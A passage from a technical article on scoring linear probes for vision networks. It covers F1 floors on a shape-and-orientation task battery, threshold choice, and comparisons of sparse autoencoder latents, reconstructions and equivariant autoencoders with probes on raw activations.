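Turning the whole image turns every shape by the same angle, so a probe can work out which way a C in the top left faces from the shapes in the other three quadrants. Any shape with four orientations reveals the angle. At least one of those quadrants holds such a shape 98% of the time, since the chance that all three hold a rectangle or a diagonal line is (1/4)³. A high score on SO or SPO is therefore no evidence that a network represents which orientation belongs to which shape. Testing that would take drawings in which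 the shapes turn separately, much as matched pairs test whether a network represents which colour belongs to which object.

Without flips, a linear probe can answer all 180 questions from 36 numbers. Of these, 32 are 1 or 0 according to whether each shape is in each quadrant, and the other four mark which way the image is turned. For an SPO task on a shape with four orientations, the probe adds the number for the shape and quadrant to the number for the turn and answers yes if the sum exceeds 1.5. For S, it adds the shape's four quadrant numbers and answers yes if the sum exceeds 0.5. For SO, it adds the four quadrant numbers and 3.5 times the turn's number, and answers yes if the total exceeds 4. For the rectangle and the diagonal line, it uses the sum of two turn numbers instead of a single one.

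So the 180 scores are far from independent. If a representation has no information about the turn, scores on all 28 SO tasks and all 112 SPO tasks will be lower for that one reason.

With flips, knowing the orientation of one shape no longer determines the orientation of another for some shapes. A C that opens to the right looks the same after a top-to-bottom flip, but the corner of an L with equal arms would move from the bottom left to the top left, so seeing the C would leave two possible orientations for the L.

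### The score of always answering yes

Because most of the answers are no, Erdogan and Lucic report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, instead of accuracy. A probe that answers yes to every image finds all the yes-images, so its recall is 1. Its precision is the base rate p. Its score is therefore

F1 = 2 × p × 1 / (p + 1) = 2p / (1 + p)

This is the best expected score that a probe can get without using the activations. In *The Dutch Draw*, van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues (2022) considered every classifier that answers yes to a random selection of the examples. A classifier that selects a share t of the examples has an expected F1 of 2pt / (p + t), which rises with t and so is highest when the classifier selects everything. On an S task, tossing a coin for each image would score about 0.45, and always answering yes would score 0.59.

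| Tasks | Number | Base rate | F1 of always answering yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 8 | 41.4% | 0.59 |
| SP | 32 | 12.5% | 0.22 |
| SO, four orientations | 24 | 10.3% | 0.19 |
| SO, two orientations | 4 | 20.7% | 0.34 |
| SPO, four orientations | 96 | 3.1% | 0.06 |
| SPO, two orientations | 16 | 6.3% | 0.12 |

The last column gives the floor for each kind of task, and a published F1 is hard to interpret without it. For example, an F1 of 0.5 would be poor on an S task but good on an SPO task.

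Trained classifiers sometimes score below the floor. Van de Bijl and colleagues fitted five standard methods to data on 303 heart patients, of whom 139 were labelled yes, so the floor was 0.63. A decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier scored lower. The test set was only a tenth of the data, or about 30 patients, so chance may have played a part, but the researchers treat such a result as a serious warning about the model.

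### Scoring below the floor with useful information

For probes on rare tasks, that warning can be misleading, because F1 depends on the cut-off as well as on the information in the representation. A probe usually outputs a probability, and by default it predicts yes when the probability exceeds 0.5. On a rare task, the probability may never exceed 0.5, even when the evidence is strong.

Suppose an SPO task has 3,200 test images, of which 100 are yes-images. A probe gives a probability of 0.25 to 400 images, including all 100 yes-images, and a probability of zero to the rest. These probabilities are exactly right, since a quarter of the 400 are yes-images and none of the rest are. With a cut-off of 0.5, the probe never answers yes, so its F1 is 0, below the floor of 0.06. With a cut-off of 0.2, its recall is 1, its precision is 0.25 and its F1 is 0.40. The AUROC is 0.95 with either cut-off.

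Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that if a probe's probabilities are calibrated, the cut-off that maximises F1 is half of the highest F1 the probe can reach. Calibrated means, for instance, that a quarter of the images given a probability of 0.25 are yes-images. In the example, the highest F1 is 0.40, so the best cut-off is 0.2. Since F1 can't exceed 1, the best cut-off is never above 0.5, and for rare tasks it is often far below.

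Some published scores on SPO tasks are below 0.01 for probes that could use only one input. These scores alone are not enough to conclude that the inputs contained nothing relevant.

The researcher can avoid the problem by choosing the cut-off for each task on validation images. A probe with no information then answers yes to everything, as Lipton and colleagues also proved, and scores at the floor. Apart from sampling noise, the floor is then the minimum score, and a probe that still scores below it has probably overfitted.

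### Averaging scores across the groups

The main comparison in Erdogan and Lucic averages F1 over the four groups of tasks. The floor averages 0.27 over the groups but only 0.14 over all 180 tasks, because 112 of them are SPO tasks. An average F1 of 0.25 would therefore be below the floor when averaging by group, but above it when averaging by task. Averaging by group also gives each S task 14 times the weight of an SPO task.

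Weights can be changed, but the scales would still differ. Let r be the probe's recall and f its false-alarm rate, the share of no-images to which it answers yes. Then

F1 = 2rp / (rp + p + f(1 − p))

For shapes with four orientations, if r = 0.9 and f = 0.05 on every task, F1 is 0.91 on S, 0.80 on SP, 0.77 on SO and 0.52 on SPO. The probe separates yes-images from no-images equally well in all four groups, so F1 falls only because yes-images become rarer.

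Two papers on scoring classifiers argue against F1 for this reason. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) argues for AUROC, and *Balanced Accuracy* (2025), which is about choosing language models to grade other models' answers, argues for balanced accuracy. In the example above, balanced accuracy is 0.925 in every group, but unlike F1, it doesn't reflect that 63% of the probe's yes-answers in the SPO tasks are wrong. For rare tasks it is best to report both F1 and balanced accuracy.

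The average also gives rare tasks more influence on comparisons. Lipton and colleagues note that with well-chosen cut-offs, F1 on a rare label can fall anywhere between nearly zero and one, while F1 on a common label is always high. Here F1 can range from 0.06 to 1 on most SPO tasks and from 0.59 to 1 on S tasks. A large gap on SPO can therefore outweigh a smaller gap on S, even when the smaller gap covers more of its available range.

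Flach and Kull (2015), in *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves*, trace such difficulties to "incoherent scale assumptions" and propose rescaling precision and recall by the base rate. Applied to F1, their formula is

gain = (F1 − p) / ((1 − p) × F1)

A perfect probe has a gain of 1, and one that always answers yes has a gain of exactly 0.5 at any base rate. An F1 of 0.40 corresponds to a gain of about 0.95 on an SPO task with a base rate of 1/32, 0.79 on an SP task and −0.06 on an S task. Gains are easier to average than F1 scores, but they have no lower limit, so a few F1 scores near zero can dominate the average. Reporting the four groups separately is simpler and loses less information.

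### What each group tests

Rotation leaves the answer to an S task unchanged, because a drawing that contains a C still contains one after a quarter turn. The answers to SP, SO and SPO tasks can change, because a quarter turn clockwise moves a C from the top left to the top right and changes the direction in which it opens. Only S tasks can therefore be solved from rotation-invariant information alone.

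Suppose a rotation-invariant representation gives the same vector for all four orientations of a drawing but keeps every other detail. A sufficiently flexible probe could then answer every S question correctly, but it couldn't classify which way a C faces, because all four orientations of the C produce identical activations.

Its score on SO depends on the cut-off. If the drawing contains a C, the probability that the C faces up is 1/4, and if it doesn't, the probability is zero. With a cut-off of 0.5, the probe never predicts yes and its F1 is 0. With the best cut-off, it predicts yes whenever there is a C, which gives a precision of 1/4, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.40. That is about twice the floor of 0.19 for a representation with no information about orientation. AUROC has the same problem, since it would be about 0.83.

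By the same reasoning, the best F1 for shapes with four orientations is about 0.46 on SP tasks and 0.40 on SPO tasks. In an SPO task, a C can be in the top left and face up for at most one of the four turns, so the probability of this is again 1/4 or zero. To support a claim that a network represents orientation, a probe therefore has to score above 0.40, a threshold well above the floor, on an SO or SPO task.

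A better test of orientation uses only the images that contain the shape. The base rate is then 1/4 for a shape with four orientations. A rotation-invariant representation gives an AUROC of 0.5, so a score reliably above 0.5 is evidence of information about orientation. That information may still come from the other shapes, because all four shapes turn together.

Failing SO is not necessarily a defect. Erdogan and Lucic also probe networks on photographs of galaxies, which have 4 possible labels, and of blood cells, which have 18. Turning or flipping a picture doesn't change these labels, so S is the only one of the four groups that resembles them. The 172 tasks in the other groups test for information that a good classifier of galaxies could discard.

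The battery also doesn't test whether a network can tell a shape from an empty space, because every quadrant contains a shape. It has no tasks about the number of copies of a shape or the relation between two shapes, such as whether the C is to the left of the rectangle.

### Building a new battery

Suppose a researcher wants to test whether a network keeps track of which colour belongs to which shape. Each drawing has four quadrants, and each quadrant holds one of five shapes in one of three colours, all chosen independently. The shapes are never rotated.

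1. **List the factors and the values a viewer can distinguish.** Here they are five shapes, three colours and four positions. A rectangle would get two orientations, not four, if orientation were a factor.

2. **Cross the factors.** There are five shapes, three colours and 15 combinations of the two, for 23 descriptions in all. Each can apply to the whole image or to one of the four quadrants, which gives 23 × 5 = 115 tasks.

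3. **Calculate the base rate and floor of each task, then compare the base rates with the generated labels.** A disagreement of more than sampling noise means that either the calculation or the program is wrong.

| Question | Tasks | Base rate | F1 of always answering yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| This colour anywhere | 3 | 80% | 0.89 |
| This shape anywhere | 5 | 59% | 0.74 |
| This colour in this quadrant | 12 | 33% | 0.50 |
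| This shape and colour together, anywhere | 15 | 24% | 0.39 |
| This shape in this quadrant | 20 | 20% | 0.33 |
| This shape and colour in this quadrant | 60 | 6.7% | 0.13 |

The first row shows that F1 is a poor choice when yes-answers are common. A probe that has learned nothing about colour gets an F1 of 0.89, so the researcher should reverse the question ("is this colour missing?") or use balanced accuracy.

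4. **Work out what a representation would score if it lacked the information of interest.** A network might represent which colours and shapes are present but not how they go together. Some of its answers to "is there a red triangle?" would still be right, because an image without any red or without a triangle can't contain one. The researcher can estimate this score by fitting a probe to the colour and shape labels alone, without any activations. Only a higher score shows that the network connects the two.

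5. **Set the number of images by the rarest task.** With 200 yes-images in the test set and a recall of 0.8, the standard error of the recall is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or about 0.03. The rarest tasks here have a base rate of 1/15, so this takes 3,000 test images. For the SPO tasks with a base rate of 1/32, it takes 6,400. The training set needs enough yes-images too. Because a program draws the images, the researcher can also generate extra yes-images for the rare tasks, provided that the floors take the new base rates into account.

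6. **Make sure that there are enough different images.** If the shapes in the battery with 180 tasks always have the same size and sit at the same point in their quadrants, there are at most 8⁴ × 4 = 16,384 different drawings without flips. A random training set of 10,000 would contain about 46% of them, so nearly half of the test images would be exact copies of training images. Varying the size and exact position prevents this. So does keeping every copy and turn of an arrangement in the same set.

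7. **Report each group separately, next to its floor, base rate and number of tasks.** If a single average is necessary, state whether it gives equal weight to groups or to tasks, and include the average floor calculated in the same way.

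## Probing the features of a sparse autoencoder

Linear probes trained on a set of yes-or-no questions can also test a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Each probe takes the SAE's latents, or its reconstruction of the activation, as input instead of the original activation. If one latent corresponds to "triangle", a probe trained on that latent alone should detect triangles.

The latents, like a later layer of a network, can't add information about triangles, but a probe may score higher on them than on the raw activations because the encoder is nonlinear. A high score on the latents therefore doesn't show that the answer was linearly accessible in the base model, which has to be tested with a probe on the raw activations.

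### The procedure

1. Train the SAE on activations from the chosen layer of the base model. This step needs no labels, but it is safest to leave out the test images.
2. Freeze the SAE and encode the labelled images.
3. If the SAE works on patches, pool each latent over the patches, so that every image has one number per latent.
4. On the training images only, subtract each latent's mean over the no-images from its mean over the yes-images.
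5. Keep the latents with the largest differences, ignoring the sign. The number kept is the truncation length.
6. Fit a linear probe to these latents and score it on the test images.
7. Fit a probe to the raw activations with the same care, and report both scores.

If the SAE was trained on single patches, encoding has to come before pooling, because the encoder is nonlinear and encoding the average of 196 patches does not give the average of their encodings. As with raw activations, averaging dilutes a latent that is active on only a few patches, so max pooling is often better for small shapes.

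Ranking the latents on the test images would inflate the score. An SAE may have 12,000 latents, and even if none were related to triangles, the largest difference in means would typically be about four standard errors from zero by chance. In the study of construction sites, Zhou also trained SAEs at five places in a network, ranked the latents on one set of images and scored them on another.

Randomly chosen latents are a useful baseline. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies language models, compares probes on selected latents with probes on 20 randomly chosen active latents and with probes on the full activation.

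### An example with four latents

Suppose an SAE has only four latents and the training set has eight drawings, four of which contain a triangle.

| Latent | Values with a triangle | Values without | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 4, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 9, 3, 6, 2 | 2, 7, 1, 4 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0 |

Latent 1 is active for upright triangles and latent 2 for inverted ones. Latent 3 roughly follows the amount of ink, and latent 4 has nothing to do with triangles.

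With a truncation length of 1, the probe uses only latent 1. It identifies two of the four triangles and has no false positives, so it classifies 75% of the drawings correctly. A length of 2 adds latent 3, but the best linear probe still gets 75%. A length of 3 adds latent 2, and the probe classifies every drawing correctly.

Latent 3 came second only because its values are large. AUROC ignores scale, and it scores latents 1 and 2 at 0.75 each and latent 3 at 0.66. Ranking by AUROC would therefore have required just two latents. Dividing each difference by the latent's standard deviation has the same effect here.

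A probe on the reconstruction can do worse than a probe on the latents that produced it. The reconstruction ĥ is a sum of decoder columns dⱼ weighted by the latents zⱼ, so a linear probe with weights w computes

w · ĥ + b = Σⱼ (w · dⱼ) zⱼ + constant

A linear probe on the reconstruction is a linear probe on the latents whose weights must take the form w · dⱼ, whereas a probe fitted directly to the latents can have any weights. Suppose the columns for latents 1 and 2 are equally long and point in opposite directions. A probe on the reconstruction must then give those latents opposite weights. Whatever its other weights, its score for the second drawing without a triangle lies between its scores for the first and third drawings with one, so it can't classify all three correctly.

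If the reconstruction is accurate, a linear probe fails in the same way on the raw activation but succeeds on the latents. The encoder has split one axis into positive and negative halves, as the second layer did in the first section's example.

The choice of input therefore changes the question that the probe answers:

| Input to the probe | What a high score supports | What else could cause a low score |
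|---|---|---|
| One latent | A single unit matches the concept | The concept is split over several latents |
| A few latents | A small group of units covers the concept | The ranking picked latents that repeat one another |
| All latents | The latents kept the information in an accessible form | The probe has too many weights for the number of images |
| Reconstruction | The information survived encoding and decoding | The SAE dropped a detail that hardly affects its reconstruction error |

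### One latent

A one-latent probe has only one weight and one threshold, so its performance depends almost entirely on the latent. Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) used such probes on DINOv3, a vision transformer, in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on 100 million patch activations from ImageNet photographs, then looked for the latent that best matched each object class in ADE20K, a dataset of scenes with every region labeled.

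Their main score was average precision, which summarises precision over all thresholds and is about equal to the base rate for a useless probe. The best single latents scored 0.224 on average across classes. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activations vary most, scored 0.093, and k-means clustering scored 0.031. The SAE offered many more latents to choose from than PCA had components, which favours the SAE. But k-means had 16,384 clusters and did worst, so the number of candidates can't fully explain the difference.

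Only 26% of the classes had a latent with an average precision of at least 0.3. A different SAE, which uses TopK and also has to reconstruct activations from small subsets of its latents, raised this share to 58% and the average score to 0.389. The same kind of SAE on another vision transformer, Perception Encoder, scored only 0.110. In photographs of fish, common body parts had better-matching latents than rare ones.

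A base model may represent a concept even if no SAE latent matches it. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a linear probe on all 256 entries of the activation predicted the error in a particle's estimated direction with an AUROC of 0.925, but no single latent passed the study's tests for that concept. The probe could combine all the entries and was trained with labels, whereas the SAE learned its latents without them.

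### A few latents

SAEs often split a concept over several latents. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bird's striped belly, which might activate one latent for stripes and another for bellies. Choosing the latents with the best individual scores doesn't solve this, because they may all cover the same images.

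Klotz and colleagues instead build the group one latent at a time. They treat a latent as "on" whenever its value is above zero and choose the one that best matches the label. They then remove the positive images that this latent covers and choose the next latent to match those that remain. The group's prediction is positive if any of its latents is on, and the search stops when adding another latent no longer improves the group's F1. The method uses no classifier, so the result is easy to interpret.

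They recommend choosing each latent by F0.5, a version of F1 that weights precision more than recall. In the four-latent example, latent 3 is on for every drawing, yet its F1 is 0.67, the same as for latents 1 and 2. Under F0.5, latents 1 and 2 score 0.83 and latent 3 scores 0.56. The search therefore takes latent 1, removes the two upright triangles, and finds that latent 2 exactly matches the two that remain.

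A larger SAE has more latents to choose from, so its best match to a label tends to score higher even if the SAE has learned nothing. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. In their experiments on CLIP, a vision transformer trained on images and captions, and on DINOv2, groups of latents consistently matched the labels better than single latents.

A group of latents can still match a label because it responds to something that usually occurs with the label. To test for this, Klotz and colleagues generated pairs of images that differ in one attribute, such as a bird whose belly changes from plain to striped. The latents for "striped" should switch on and those for "plain" should switch off. This matched-pair test needs no new probe.

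### All latents: ImageNet and its shifted versions

The most cited comparison between latents and raw activations in vision is probably *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, by Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025). They trained SAEs on the final image embeddings of DINOv2, CLIP and a ResNet for the 1.2 million ImageNet training images, trying three kinds of SAE, three widths and seven levels of sparsity. For each network they fitted one linear classifier to the embeddings and another to the SAE's latents, with the same training settings, and tested both on ImageNet's validation images.

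They also tested the classifiers, without refitting them, on four image sets that share ImageNet's labels. ImageNet-V2 contains newly collected photographs, ImageNet-Sketch contains pencil sketches, and ImageNet-A contains photographs chosen because they are hard to classify. ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions.

The main results are for SAEs with eight times as many latents as the embedding has entries:

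| Input to the classifier | Validation | V2 | Sketch | A | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 embedding | 83.23 | 75.00 | 62.18 | 58.19 | 75.15 |
| DINOv2 latents | 83.84 | 75.46 | 63.38 | 61.83 | 66.31 |
| CLIP embedding | 79.67 | 70.16 | 53.50 | 42.07 | 57.54 |
| CLIP latents | 81.85 | 72.54 | 53.83 | 39.56 | 55.77 |
| ResNet embedding | 80.14 | 68.61 | 28.75 | 5.00 | 27.34 |
| ResNet latents | 78.28 | 66.38 | 25.37 | 2.61 | 23.21 |

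Olson and colleagues conclude that SAE features improve generalisation to shifted images, but the table doesn't support this as a general claim. SAE features give higher accuracy in five of the 12 comparisons on shifted images and lower accuracy in seven. Averaged over the four shifted sets, they lower accuracy by 0.9 points for DINOv2, 0.4 for CLIP and 3.0 for the ResNet.

The results for individual networks are mixed. DINOv2's latents gain 3.6 points on ImageNet-A but lose 8.8 on ImageNet-R, by far the largest change in the table. CLIP's latents gain about two points on the validation images and on V2, the set most like them, and lose about two on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. The ResNet's latents are worse on every test set, which Olson and colleagues attribute to the ResNet being trained only on ImageNet.

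The SAE latents helped two of the three networks on images like those used to train the SAE and the classifier. Even this result needs some care, because the classifier trained on the latents is larger. The DINOv2 embedding has 1,536 entries and the SAE has 12,288 latents, so a classifier for 1,000 classes grows from about 1.5 million weights to 12.3 million.

Olson and colleagues trained SAEs of the same width without any penalty on active latents and got results similar to those for the raw embeddings. Extra width alone therefore probably doesn't explain the gains.

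Tuning is harder to rule out as an explanation for the gains. Olson and colleagues used the same settings for every classifier. They acknowledge that more tuning might raise the baseline scores, but they lacked the computing power to try it. Settings that suit 12,288 sparse inputs may not suit 1,536 dense ones. DINOv2's validation gain is only 0.61 points, while two published linear probes of a single DINOv2 network differ by about three points, evidently because they were fitted differently.

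Another experiment by Olson and colleagues suggests that the latents' sparsity sometimes lowers the classifier's accuracy. Accuracy for CLIP dropped when the SAE was very sparse, but the sparsest SAEs recovered high accuracy when the researchers skipped the encoder's activation function, which sets negative values to zero. Without that function the encoder is linear, so any linear classifier on its output is equivalent to a linear classifier on the embedding.

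### Do single latents match broader categories?

The same study tested individual latents without fitting a probe. ImageNet's classes come from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges concepts in a hierarchy, with "corgi" under "dog". For each latent, Olson and colleagues listed the classes that activate it and found the smallest WordNet category containing all of them. The latent's ontological coverage is the share of that category's classes that are on the list. If the list includes three of the category's four classes, the coverage is 0.75.

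| Units, from all 40 layers of DINOv2 | Number of units | Coverage above 0.99 | Coverage above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE latents | 491,520 | 479 | 593 |
| Random vectors | 491,520 | 6 | 6 |
| Original units | 61,440 | 0 | 0 |

The SAE has eight times as many latents as there are original units, but that doesn't explain the gap between 479 and 6. At the SAE's rate, about 60 original units would have passed. In layer 36, 90 latents completely matched a category of several classes, such as whales, warships or woodwind instruments.

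However, these successes occur in only about one latent in a thousand. The measure also favours sparse units. A unit that is active for most images can't match a narrow category such as whales, even if its largest values all occur on whale images. The counts support the claim that some latents match human categories far better than the original units do, but they don't show that most latents are meaningful.

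### All latents: two studies from 2026

In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, Filus and Pokuciński (2026) trained 18 SAEs on each of three networks, varying the width, the number K of active latents and the kind of TopK rule. They then fitted linear probes for the 100 classes of Mini-ImageNet, a small subset of ImageNet. Probes on the raw activations did better than probes on the SAE latents every time.

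| Base model | Raw activation | Best SAE | Worst SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, convolutional version | 93.08% | 92.36% | 89.80% |
| CLIP | 89.83% | 88.24% | 56.45% |
| BLIP-2 | 96.49% | 95.47% | 89.42% |

For each network, the best SAE had K = 64 and the worst had K = 10. CLIP's best and worst SAEs both had 4,096 latents, so keeping too few latents active can alone reduce a probe's accuracy by a third. Width had much less effect at K = 64, where the DINOv3 scores fell slightly as the SAE grew.

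Probes on CLIP's sparse autoencoder latents did better than probes on its raw embedding in Olson and colleagues' study but worse in Filus and Pokuciński's, probably in part because of the number of labelled images. Olson and colleagues trained their classifier on 1.2 million, while Filus and Pokuciński used Mini-ImageNet, which has 60,000 in all. A probe on the latents has many more weights, so it needs more examples. Filus and Pokuciński also used the same penalty for every probe and stopped each fit after 25 passes, which may not have been enough. They trained the probes for use in another experiment, not to compare the two inputs.

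In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) addressed the tuning objection by searching for the best learning rate and weight decay separately for each kind of input. They compared probes on raw DINOv3 patch activations with probes on the latents of ordinary SAEs and of SAEs whose latents switch on in small groups. The probes on latents did better than the probes on raw activations at ImageNet classification. At labelling the regions of a scene and estimating the depth of each patch, they came close to the probes on raw activations but never did better.

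Classification was the only one of these tasks that required pooling over patches, which may explain the difference. Fel and colleagues kept each latent's largest absolute value over the image. If a latent matches dog ears, its maximum shows whether the image contains dog ears. An entry of a raw activation mixes many concepts, so its maximum is less informative. If so, the latents help because they are easier to pool, and a probe with attention on the raw patches might do equally well. Pooling can't explain the gains that Olson and colleagues found, since their SAEs received one vector per image.

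### Probing the reconstruction

The reconstruction has as many entries as the raw activation, so probes on the two have the same number of weights. A gap between the probes' scores then shows what the SAE lost, without the complication of a wider input. Erdogan and Lucic fitted their shape-battery probes to reconstructions and applied the truncation length to the reconstruction's entries.

Probe accuracy can drop a lot even when an SAE's reconstruction error is small. The SAE's training loss weights each direction only by how much the activations vary along it. If information about triangles accounts for 0.1% of the variation, an SAE can discard it and still reconstruct the other 99.9%.

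In *Beyond Interpretability*, Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the loss for CLIP without training a classifier. CLIP can classify an image by choosing the written class name whose embedding is closest to the image's. They replaced the image embedding with three versions of an SAE's reconstruction and tested each on three datasets, using CLIP networks with 32-pixel and 16-pixel patches. Accuracy fell in 15 of the 18 cases. For the network with 32-pixel patches, accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet fell from 56.6% to between 30.6% and 39.5%.

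These losses are probably larger than a new probe would show. The class-name embeddings stay fixed, so any systematic shift in the reconstruction lowers accuracy, while a new probe could adjust to it. A fixed classifier tests whether the reconstruction can replace the activation inside a working system, and a new probe tests whether the reconstruction still contains the information.

### Editing single latents in patches

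Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, fitted linear classifiers to raw patch activations instead of the usual SAE features, and used the SAE to change those activations. Their SAEs had 24,576 latents, 32 for each dimension of a patch's activation, and were trained on activations from layer 11 of two vision transformers, CLIP and DINOv2.

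To find a latent for a concept, a user selects the image patches that show it, such as those covering a bird's blue feathers. The software encodes each patch, sums the latents over the selection and shows other images that strongly activate the top latents. The user then lowers one latent and checks whether the classifier's prediction changes.

Because reconstructions lose information, Stevens and colleagues add the reconstruction error back after each edit. If they change latent j from zⱼ to zⱼ′, the new activation is

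h′ = (h − ĥ) + ĥ′ = h − (zⱼ − zⱼ′)dⱼ

The edit moves the activation only along the decoder column of the edited latent. The SAE's reconstruction error does not change, so it can't cause a change in the answer.

In one example, lowering a "blue feathers" latent changed the prediction from blue jay to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. In another, the classifier labelled the regions of a scene. Suppressing a "sand" latent in every patch changed the labels of the sandy patches to "earth, ground" and "water" and left the other labels almost unchanged. On this task, the classifier's average overlap with the true regions was 35.1%.

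Unlike a probe's score, these tests show that a latent's direction affects a later decision. But Stevens and colleagues trained the classifier that makes this decision, so the edits don't show that the base model used the direction for its own task. The evidence is also limited to individual examples found by browsing. A stronger test would edit many images and compare the results with those of equally large changes along random directions.

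Stevens and colleagues also compared the two networks by searching for matching latents. In CLIP, they found a latent that was active for Brazilian scenes, including the flag and the pavements of Copacabana, but not for Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. The closest latent in DINOv2 was most active for lamps. They conclude that DINOv2 lacks such cultural concepts. This goes beyond the evidence, because the concept could be spread over many latents or lost by the SAE. Fitting a linear probe for "Brazil" to DINOv2's raw activations would test this more directly.

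## Results for sparse autoencoders on the shape battery

In the four-latent example, upright and inverted triangles had separate latents, so a probe limited to one latent missed half of the triangles. Erdogan and Lucic argue that ordinary SAEs face this problem whenever the same thing appears in several orientations. Unless the base model is rotation-invariant, a C produces a different activation in each orientation, so an SAE needs up to four directions to represent it. A small SAE has too few latents for this, and although a large one has enough, it has to fit four times as many directions into the same space, where they overlap and are harder to recover.

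Some networks seem to have separate directions for separate orientations. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) describes earlier work that found families of neurons in image networks, where each neuron in a family detects curves at a different angle. As a curve rotates, the activity passes from one neuron to the next. An SAE with four latents for a C might therefore describe its base model correctly, but it would not capture that the four latents are related by rotation.

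### One latent and a rotation matrix

The equivariant SAE that Erdogan and Lucic propose has one set of latents for all four orientations. Equivariant means changing in a matching, predictable way when the image is transformed. Write h(x) for the activation of image x and gᵖx for the image after p quarter turns. They extend the linear representation hypothesis as follows:

h(gᵖx) ≈ Mᵖh(x) ≈ Σᵢ zᵢ(x) Mᵖdᵢ

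The strengths zᵢ stay the same when the image turns, and the matrix M changes every direction dᵢ. The encoder E and decoder D learn to ignore the rotation and rebuild the activation of the unrotated, or canonical, image. Multiplying by M p times then gives the activation of the image as the network received it:

D(E(h(gᵖx))) ≈ h(x)

MᵖD(E(h(gᵖx))) ≈ h(gᵖx)

Suppose an activation has two entries. A drawing without a C gives (0, 0), and a drawing with a C gives (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) or (0, −1), depending on the C's rotation. Latents can't be negative, so an ordinary SAE needs four of them to reconstruct these activations. An equivariant SAE needs only one, which has a value of 1 whenever there is a C. Its decoder outputs (1, 0), and M, which here rotates a vector by 90°, maps this to (0, 1) when p = 1.

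A standard encoder, with one linear layer and a ReLU, couldn't compute that latent. To give 0 for (0, 0), its offset would have to be zero or negative, and then it couldn't be active for both (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Two layers are enough, because the first can compute the positive and negative parts of each entry and the second can add them up. Erdogan and Lucic use two-layer encoders for a different reason, citing evidence that more expressive encoders find more interpretable features.

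They learn M separately from the SAE, by minimising

‖h(gᵖx) − Mᵖh(x)‖²

M starts as the identity matrix, which would be correct if rotation had no effect on the activations. When the images can also be flipped, a second matrix R handles the flip. The approach assumes that one matrix can describe the effect of a rotation on every image. In all three base models, the learned transformation explained more than 97% of the variation.

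### Three losses and five baselines

Erdogan and Lucic tried three ways to make the latents invariant. Here h is the activation of the canonical image, h′ is the activation of a transformed copy, and λ is the weight on the invariance term, which they set to 1.

| Version | Loss |
|---|---|
| Canonical | ‖h − D(E(h′))‖² |
| Latent invariance | ‖h − D(E(h))‖² + λ‖E(h) − E(h′)‖² |
| Output invariance | ‖h − D(E(h))‖² + λ‖D(E(h)) − D(E(h′))‖² |

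The canonical loss trains for both reconstruction and invariance with a single term. The other two losses train reconstruction only on canonical activations and add a penalty when a transformed copy gives a different result. The transformed copies affect only the encoder under latent invariance, but they also change the decoder's directions under output invariance.

All three need pairs of images with the canonical image in each pair identified. The canonical loss comes from *Learning Group Actions on Latent Representations* (Jin, Shrivastava and Fletcher, 2024), which trained an autoencoder on pairs of images and the transformation relating each pair.

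Two of the five baselines were ordinary TopK SAEs, a narrow one with as many latents as the equivariant SAE and a wide one with four times as many. Another two were archetypal SAEs, narrow and wide, whose directions must be weighted averages of real activations. The fifth was Gorton's group crosscoder, which takes the activation of one image and reconstructs the activations of all its transformed copies. Its decoder has a separate block of weights for each transformation, so the blocks need not be related by a single matrix.

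The ordinary and archetypal SAEs were also trained on transformed images, but without the pairing. In the 2025 version of the paper, the ordinary SAEs had linear encoders and the equivariant SAEs had two-layer encoders, so the extra layer might have explained the equivariant SAEs' gains. The 2026 revision uses two-layer encoders for both.

### F1 scores on the 180 tasks

The probes were boosted decision trees, with 100 trees per task and a maximum depth of 6. They took the autoencoder's reconstruction as input, so a truncation length of 1 means one entry of the reconstructed activation, not one latent. The published scores are averages over three base models (an MLP, a convolutional network and a vision transformer) and three random seeds.

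With rotations only, TopK set to 4 and a truncation length of 4, the F1 scores were:

| Tasks | Always answering yes | Archetypal | Ordinary | Ordinary, wide | Canonical | Latent invariance | Output invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.59 | 0.610 | 0.667 | 0.627 | 0.745 | 0.741 | 0.747 |
| SO | 0.21 | 0.510 | 0.563 | 0.464 | 0.760 | 0.767 | 0.764 |
| SP | 0.22 | 0.212 | 0.274 | 0.222 | 0.405 | 0.398 | 0.402 |
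| SPO | 0.07 | 0.262 | 0.343 | 0.275 | 0.509 | 0.501 | 0.511 |

The three equivariant versions scored nearly the same, and all of them beat every baseline. The wide archetypal SAE, which the table omits, did worst in all four groups. The wide ordinary SAE had room for a separate latent per orientation but did worse than the narrow one.

The next table compares the narrow ordinary SAE (first number) with the canonical version of the equivariant SAE (second number) at every setting, again with rotations only.

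| TopK | Truncation length | S | SO | SP | SPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| | *Always answering yes* | *0.59* | *0.21* | *0.22* | *0.07* |
| 4 | 1 | 0.339 / 0.462 | 0.106 / 0.450 | 0.015 / 0.075 | 0.008 / 0.078 |
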